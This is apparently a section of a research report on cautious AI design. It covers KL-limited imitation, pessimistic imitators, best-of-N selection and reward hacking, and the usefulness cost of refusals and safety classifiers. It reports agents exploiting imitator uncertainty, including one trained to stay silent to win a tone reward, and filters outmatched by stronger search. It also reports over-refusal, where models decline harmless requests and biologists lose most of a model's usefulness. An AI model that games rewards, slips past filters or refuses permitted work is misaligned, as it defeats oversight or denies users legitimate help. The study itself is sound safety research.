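The divergence measures how much evidence an observer can expect to gather that the actions came from the trained model and not from the base model. If the base model takes some action one time in a million and the trained model always takes it, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A limit of 1 nat would let the trained model take this action up to about 9.5% of the time, and a limit of 10 nats up to about 76%. By comparison, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could take it at most once in 100,000 choices.

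KL still has an important advantage over some alternatives. If the base model gives an action zero probability, any chance of taking it makes the divergence infinite, so a KL limit rules it out. Designers could instead limit the total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a limit, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. The limit could let an AI put 1% of its probability on something that no person would ever do.

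### An imitator that cannot rule things out

The base model usually only imitates the people whom designers trust, and Cohen and colleagues show that this can undo the protection. Suppose a cook would never put solvent in a burrito, but a model trained on the cook's behavior assigns solvent a 1% probability in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI that uses solvent 1% of the time can then have zero KL divergence from the model, even though its divergence from the cook is infinite.

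The model has no data on how the cook acts in that kitchen, so it is reasonable for it to leave some probability on solvent. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe how the trusted people act. It gives more weight to shorter programs, drops those inconsistent with the data, and averages the predictions of the rest.

Their main theorem shows that once something simple has happened for the first time, some policy will earn almost the highest possible reward from then on while keeping a small total KL divergence from the imitator. The divergence is at most roughly the length of a program that recognizes the new event, computes the reward and searches for actions that achieve it. This bound doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved or how long the AI will go on acting.

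The proof takes any program that might describe the people and constructs a longer one that behaves identically until the new event, then maximizes the reward. Both programs fit the data so far equally well, so the data can't count against the longer one. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's weight, or about one millionth. The imitator therefore assigns at least that much probability to people becoming reward maximizers after the event. An AI that switches to this behavior uses up about 20 bits (14 nats) of divergence and then very little more, because the imitator comes to expect the behavior to continue. The "doom" model behind Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem relies on the same trick, but there the irrefutable possibility makes the agent more careful.

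A real program of this kind would take much more than 20 bits. But even 2,000 bits spread over a million actions is only 0.002 bits per action, so a designer who looked at the divergence per action would probably think the AI was behaving almost exactly like its base.

Training the imitator on more data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, just as an adult has fewer simple first experiences in a month than a baby does. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

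No computer could run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base model for the teacher. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

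With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. They advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

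The experiment confirms that a real imitator allows simple behavior that people would rarely show, and that training can exploit this. It doesn't confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple enough to be allowed in the same way. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here, while taking over the world would presumably need a more elaborate plan.

### Imitators that are too sure

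Neural networks can also make the opposite mistake. Rudner and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert demonstrations of simulated robot movements, and found that the networks became more certain in situations unlike the demonstrations, where they had the least reason to be. This can make the KL penalty enormous. If the robot and the imitator both choose movements from bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the centers of the curves are a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is

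$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a distance of 1, this is 0.5 if $\sigma = 1$ and 50 if $\sigma = 0.1$. The penalty pulled the robots toward the imitator's bad predictions and made training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain farther from its data, and the robots then learned much better.

For robots that need to explore, an imitator that represents its uncertainty is an improvement. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, however, the reward maximizer exploits that uncertainty. Better calibration of the base model therefore doesn't make a KL limit safe by itself. The designers also have to decide what the AI should do where the imitator is unsure.

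### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues propose that the AI treat the imitator's uncertainty as a reason not to act, which changes the principle from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the more credible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three equally credible models of the cook put the probability of solvent at 2%, 1% and 0. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to 1%, while the pessimistic one uses 0, so any KL limit rules solvent out.

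The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps assigns to it. If the true model of the people is among them, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the people's own, so an AI that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the people. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and ideally the remainder would be the probability that the AI asks a person for help.

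This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but nobody has built such an imitator. The calculations it requires are intractable, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the imitator, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same danger. They also expect the resulting AI to be "decently superhuman" at best, since it can't stray far from what people might do.

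### Selecting answers pessimistically

Simpler kinds of pessimism already work on current language models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how far best-of-N falls short of a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Here $C$ is higher when the base model rarely produces the good policy's answers, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers. More samples make it easier to find a good answer but also easier to find one that the reward model badly overrates. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 1 for 10 samples, 0.2 for 100 and 1 again for 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that for any large N there are cases where best-of-N does about as badly as the second term implies.

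Their own method changes the probability of each answer $y$ according to its score $\hat r(y)$:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The designers choose $\beta$, which sets how cautious the system is, and $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-burrito kitchen with $\beta = 0.1$, this method serves the glazed burrito about 4% of the time and has an average acceptability of 0.84. Both figures stay the same no matter how many burritos the system samples, whereas best-of-N serves the glazed burrito more often as N grows.

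An answer's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If scores span 10 times $\beta$, the method makes no answer more than 11 times as likely, while a KL penalty of the same strength could make one about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely. Wachi and colleagues used this reweighting after their safety filter, which is why their method had a limit that didn't depend on N.

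In experiments with 8,192 samples per question, the benefit depended on the reward model. On grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%. The pessimistic method avoided this loss but brought no clear gain. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant.

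### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, think that limiting the whole distribution is too blunt, because it also holds back unusual answers that are good. They lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. To detect these, they train a small network to predict what a reward model's internal activity will be when it reads an answer. The network sees only typical answers in training, so its predictions are usually worse for atypical ones. The system then chooses the answer with the highest value of

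$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y),$$

where $\alpha(y)$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Robots and game-playing agents have long used the same kind of error as a reward for exploring, and Yu and colleagues call their reversal of it "caution".

They trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K problems. They then tested it on a separate set of GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which isn't about math. The table gives accuracy with 512 samples per question.

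| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% with a smaller sample, then fell to 71.5% with a larger one. The combined method peaked at 82.6% and lost only 1.5 points, so caution prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. The penalty also worked surprisingly well on tests that the predictor hadn't been trained on.

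But on the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. The penalty helped there mainly because the reward model was so bad. One example from GSM8K suggests that familiarity measured format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because it didn't end in the required format. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Correct answers to math problems tend to be in the right format, but a dangerous answer can be as well.

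The larger networks predicted the reward model's activity with about half the error of the small ones, but accuracy with 512 samples was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger networks also predicted unfamiliar answers well, so the penalty no longer distinguished those answers from familiar ones. If this holds generally, designers can't strengthen the safeguard just by using a more accurate network.

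Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they tested only questions with a right answer. Their search was also fairly weak, using at most 512 samples. A much stronger search would maximize the score minus the penalty, which is another imperfect proxy. It could find answers that look familiar and score well but are still harmful, which is the loophole that worried Yudkowsky.

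### Stopping the search in time

Designers could also search less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-N and some similar methods, as the search gets stronger, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once.

For example, suppose the top 1% of answers by score are worthless and every other answer's true value equals its score percentile, so an answer at the 70th percentile is worth 0.7.

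| Samples | Chance of a worthless answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The best sample size is about 10. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this size from a set of answers that have both a reward model's score and a true score. In one experiment, they made the scores misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Starting at around 50 samples, a softer selection rule with the right setting earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

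HedgeTune works well for faults that show up in the sample. If a disastrous answer occurs once in a million, a set of 60,000 has only about a 6% chance of containing one, and without one the curve will seem to keep rising. The designers also need true scores, at least for a one-time calibration, and these are hardest to get for answers that people can't judge.

### How much search a filter can withstand

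If a filter accepts nothing unsafe, searching harder among the answers it accepts cannot produce an unsafe one. When Wachi and colleagues reran their simulation without the unsafe answers that had passed the filter, the unsafe rate was zero for every N. El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule of acting only where all the remaining hypotheses agree is also safe under any amount of search, provided the true hypothesis is among them. If the filter does accept some unsafe answers, how many are tolerable depends on how hard the system searches and whether the score favors them.

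Because best-of-N can multiply the chance of an unsafe result by up to N, designers who know nothing about the score need a very accurate filter. To keep that chance below one in a million with 10,000 samples, the filter must let through fewer than one unsafe answer in 10 billion. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to check about 30 billion sampled answers and find that no unsafe answer passed. Testing the finished system takes only about three million results, but the test would no longer apply if N increased or the reward model changed.

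The number of samples can also understate the strength of a search. Suppose a system builds a plan in 10 stages and takes the best of 100 options at each stage. It examines only 1,000 options, but a plan that needs an unlikely choice at every stage could become up to $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as likely. No filter could be accurate enough on average to offset a factor that large. Wachi and colleagues proved their theorems only for independent samples, and they suspect that systems that revise their answers in response to the scores could amplify a filter's errors more.

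All of these limits assume a worst-case score. If the score is unrelated to safety, the search does no extra harm. An AI that picks the burrito with the prettiest wrapper out of 10,000 is no more likely to serve a poisoned one than an AI that picks at random. The search becomes dangerous when harmful options score well because of the harm, as when a poison improves the taste or skipping safety checks saves time. Designers can measure whether a score favors safe or unsafe options, as in the comparison of Beaver and Skywork. But Wachi and colleagues note that a good result up to 256 samples doesn't guarantee one beyond that.

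Christiano's burrito judge would make the score reliable. If the judge gives poisoned burritos low ratings even when they are the best the AI can devise, a harder search makes the burritos safer. This requires a judge that remains more capable than the AI. Christiano thought it probable, though far from certain, that a judge only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker would be enough. He didn't think people could simply ask such a judge to evaluate a burrito, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge do so reliably the biggest open problem for his approach. Running the judge on 1% of the burritos could teach an AI not to poison them, but while the AI was still learning, 99 out of 100 poisoned burritos would be served unchecked.

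## What caution costs in usefulness and competition

All these safeguards limit what an AI does for its users and burden its developers, even when nothing would have gone wrong without them. A burrito kitchen that uses a cautious AI turns away customers who want a filling the AI has no examples of. It never discovers that an unfamiliar recipe is delicious and safe. Its cooks spend part of the day answering the AI's questions, and it pays for inspections of burritos that were fine. Cautious AI systems in general likewise refuse tasks, miss better but unfamiliar solutions, take up people's time, and use extra computing.

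Theory gives some idea of how much caution reduces usefulness. A learner that doesn't know the true set can still produce about half of it, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain 1,023 times before it finds the correct hypothesis among 1,024. An agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance, but that isn't enough for people who want it to do better than the mentor.

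### Small gaps over long tasks

Suppose an agent is confident enough to act on 98% of steps and stops to ask about the rest. If its doubts are independent, it finishes a 50-step task unaided with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. If it is confident on 99.9% of steps, the probability is about 95%.

| Confident on | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of steps | 82% | 36% | 0.004% |
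| 99.9% of steps | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% of steps | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The gap also matters to the people who answer the questions. A firm that runs 1,000 of these 50-step tasks a day gets about 1,000 questions a day at 98%. If each takes five minutes, answering them takes 83 hours, or about ten full-time employees. At 99.9%, the firm gets about 50 questions a day, which one person can answer in about four hours.

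In practice, doubts tend to cluster, because one odd task can raise many questions. If the 1,000 questions came in groups of ten, with each group from a single task, at most 100 tasks would be interrupted and at least 90% would finish without help. The employees would still have to answer all 1,000 questions.

### A strict filter that cost little

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured how much usefulness is lost when a very strict filter is applied. They had a language model continue pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and treated any sentence in which a character was injured as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold and generated another.

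The researchers looked for the strictest threshold that would barely affect quality. People compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, so a 50% preference for the filtered sentences would mean that the filter did not reduce quality. With the final classifier, the system discarded every sentence that scored above 0.18%. People still preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, within the margin of error of 50%. On ordinary test data, the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences.

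At this threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of all harmless sentences. Quality hardly suffered because the system could always draw another sentence. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's sentences overall, so the drawback of caution was almost entirely the extra computing needed to draw 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one used.

Drawing another answer after the filter rejects one works when there are many acceptable answers. A story can continue in thousands of good ways, but a patient with a rare disease may have only one effective treatment. If the filter rejects that treatment, drawing again won't help.

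The project also needed a lot of human labor, since people labeled all the training and test data. Ziegler and colleagues thought a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. At one minute each, 30,000 outputs would take one person about three months of full-time work, and 100 million would take more than 800 years. People can therefore label examples to train a filter, but they can't check every output in its place.

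### Refusals in current systems

Wrongly refused requests are the easiest drawback of caution to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares recent models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Programmers can reach the models without standing instructions through an interface called the API, while on claude.ai, the consumer website, the models get instructions about safety.

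| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

The website's instructions were a very good trade for Fable 5.1. They reduced unsafe responses from 5.3% to 0.5%, and in return the model refused about one in 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The refusal rate for everyday requests is presumably lower.

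Other methods refuse harmless questions more often. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compared several defenses on seven ordinary tests of subjects such as math, programming and factual knowledge, where nearly every refusal is a mistake. One existing method often refused more than 10% of the questions, while the paper reports that its own method refused almost none. Refusal counts can also include malfunctions. In *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, the open model GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90% of the items, but the GPT-oss models' most common "refusal" was an empty reply.

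The figures in the table leave out the separate classifiers that screen requests about dangerous subjects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though the company conceded that the classifiers were "stricter than would be ideal". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, called them "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating for users.

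An average like 5% hides wide variation between tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index went to the weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35%. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once using the weaker model's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. The two scores differed by only 0.2 percentage points on its overall index, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

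Most users therefore lost almost nothing, but biologists lost most of the model's usefulness. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The GPQA results also show how much a good fallback helps, since the combined system still came second when the weaker model answered the flagged questions.

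Safeguards can also interfere with unrelated work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where an earlier version of its cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

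### Computing added by classifiers

Checking every conversation also takes computing power. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less. A simple check reads activity that the main model has already computed and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more computing power. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

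The new system flagged 0.05% of requests in real traffic. If flags are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a 50-request session falls from about 17% with the old system to 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues first built a more robust classifier that used about 50% more compute than the old system, then cut its compute use by a factor of 40. If the old system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds a little under 1%. The new system was also the hardest to break of those they tested. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight of their dangerous test questions.

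Caution about chemical and biological weapons now reduces an AI's usefulness very little. But the classifier's designers knew which subjects they were worried about and could generate examples of harmful requests. Their classifier doesn't protect against dangers nobody has thought of, and those dangers were the reason for wanting an AI that acts only on close matches to positive examples.

### Plans that people cannot follow

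Tests can count the questions a cautious AI refuses, but not the solutions it never proposes or people never approve. Christiano considers an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument no physicist can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, or reject every plan they don't understand and give up a large part of what AI could do. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this loss in MONA.

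Caution will probably reduce usefulness more as AI improves, because more of the best plans will be beyond human understanding. Developers who accept such plans will then have an advantage over those who don't. If two firms start at the same size, and the incautious one grows by 30% a year and the cautious one by 20%, the incautious firm will be more than twice as large after ten years. If caution reduced growth by only one percentage point, to 29%, the incautious firm would be about 8% larger, a gap the cautious firm could probably survive.

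Christiano sees competitive pressure as the main reason that alignment is a problem at all. If people could keep what they own without competing, they could wait until they understood their AI systems. But those who move faster tend to end up with a larger share of the world's resources. In an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, he said that people worried about relying on AI may have no comparably efficient alternative, which would make opting out a very hard coordination problem.

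An incautious developer runs a greater risk of disaster, but the victims would mostly be other people, so the developer has too little reason to be cautious.

### Ways to reduce the disadvantage

Developers could use cautious systems to build better ones. Byrnes eventually wants AIs that can drive cars and run the electric grid, and suggests people might get there by bootstrapping from more cautious AIs or by using narrow, less powerful ones. A cautious AI could, for example, help researchers develop tools for checking plans, so that people could approve plans they previously had to reject. Christiano's research similarly aims for AIs that help their overseers keep up with them. Bootstrapping only works if the cautious AI is good enough at research and its developers have enough time. If they need two years and their competitors are six months behind, the competitors may release an incautious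 system first.

Byrnes would keep cautious AIs out of jobs where inaction is dangerous. An AI that designs a bridge, for example, can stop for a week while an engineer studies its question, and the only loss is time. This restriction makes abstaining much safer, but it leaves some valuable jobs to people or to other developers' AIs. It also doesn't address the problem of plans that people can't understand, which can arise even in the slowest and safest work.

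Common rules would address competition more directly. If every developer had to reject plans that people can't follow, none would lose customers to a rival by doing so. But everyone would still lose the benefits of those plans. Christiano guesses that without competition the problem might still be a third as large, because most people want to be richer next year whatever their rivals do. The rules would also have to cover every developer with a sufficiently capable AI, and inspectors would need a way to check compliance.

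A developer can also be less cautious with people it has reason to trust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations that want to do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This approach recovers some of the lost usefulness but guards only against misuse. A user's trustworthiness doesn't reduce the risk that the AI itself is mistaken about what is acceptable.

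### The incentive to loosen

Many cautious systems have an adjustable setting, such as a confidence threshold or the fraction of actions that a quantilizer keeps. Loosening it improves performance immediately, but the added risk may go unnoticed for years.

Suppose a firm's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, each with 50 steps. The firm lowers the confidence that they need to act, so they act on 99.9% of steps instead of 98%. From the first day, they finish 95% of tasks unaided, up from 36%. Suppose the change also raises the risk of a disaster from one in 10 million tasks to one in a million. The firm still has about a 69% chance of getting through the first year without a disaster, in which case its managers and competitors would see a year of excellent results.

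The agents could also have reached 99.9% by getting better at telling good steps from bad ones. Someone who looks only at finished tasks can't distinguish that improvement from a lower threshold.

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) describes an experiment that removed layers from small language models to make them cheaper to run, then retrained them to recover lost abilities. One model, from the Qwen family, originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining that included no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. To an ordinary user it would have seemed far more helpful. The average of its success rates at refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones was 73% before and 72% after, so someone who looked only at that average would have noticed almost no change. The paper therefore recommends always checking both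 rates.

Even two rates aren't enough for very rare disasters, since no test of ordinary size would include one. Developers could make the threshold harder to loosen by fixing it in advance, or by letting someone with no stake in sales decide when to change it. A shared rule would need a similar safeguard, because a developer could pass an inspection and loosen its threshold the next day.

### Whether better models make caution cheaper

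A better model should be justifiably confident in more cases. Some evidence from 2026 fits this. Cunningham and colleagues reduced refusals, compute use and successful attacks together, which changing a threshold could not have done. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a similar improvement. The company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

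Most of that gain was in everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use the model for their research. Better judgment may not help much with these requests, because the same request can come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless.

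Other results are mixed. On programming tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Fable 5.1 wrongly refused fewer requests than earlier models but handled harmful requests less safely through the API. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so it showed no clear improvement in selecting which questions to answer.

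A more capable model can also do more damage, so under Chow's rule it needs to be surer before it acts. Better judgment will let it abstain less often only if its chance of error falls faster than the relative harm of its mistakes rises. Suppose an older model has a 0.8% chance of being wrong about some request, and a mistake would do 99 times as much harm as a success would do good. The rule's limit is a 1% chance of being wrong, so the model should act. A newer model has only a 0.2% chance of being wrong about the same request, but a mistake would do 999 times as much harm as a success would do good. Its limit is 0.1%, so it should abstain, even though it is a quarter as likely to be wrong as the older model.

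Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable. The classifiers had also become more precise, so they still interrupted harmless work less often than Fable 5's had at launch. But they interrupted it more often than the classifiers for Opus 5, a less capable model.

People also give better models longer tasks. An agent that is confident on 99.9% of steps will finish 95% of 50-step tasks without help, but only about 14% of 2,000-step tasks. Its users may therefore answer as many questions as before, but about much larger projects.
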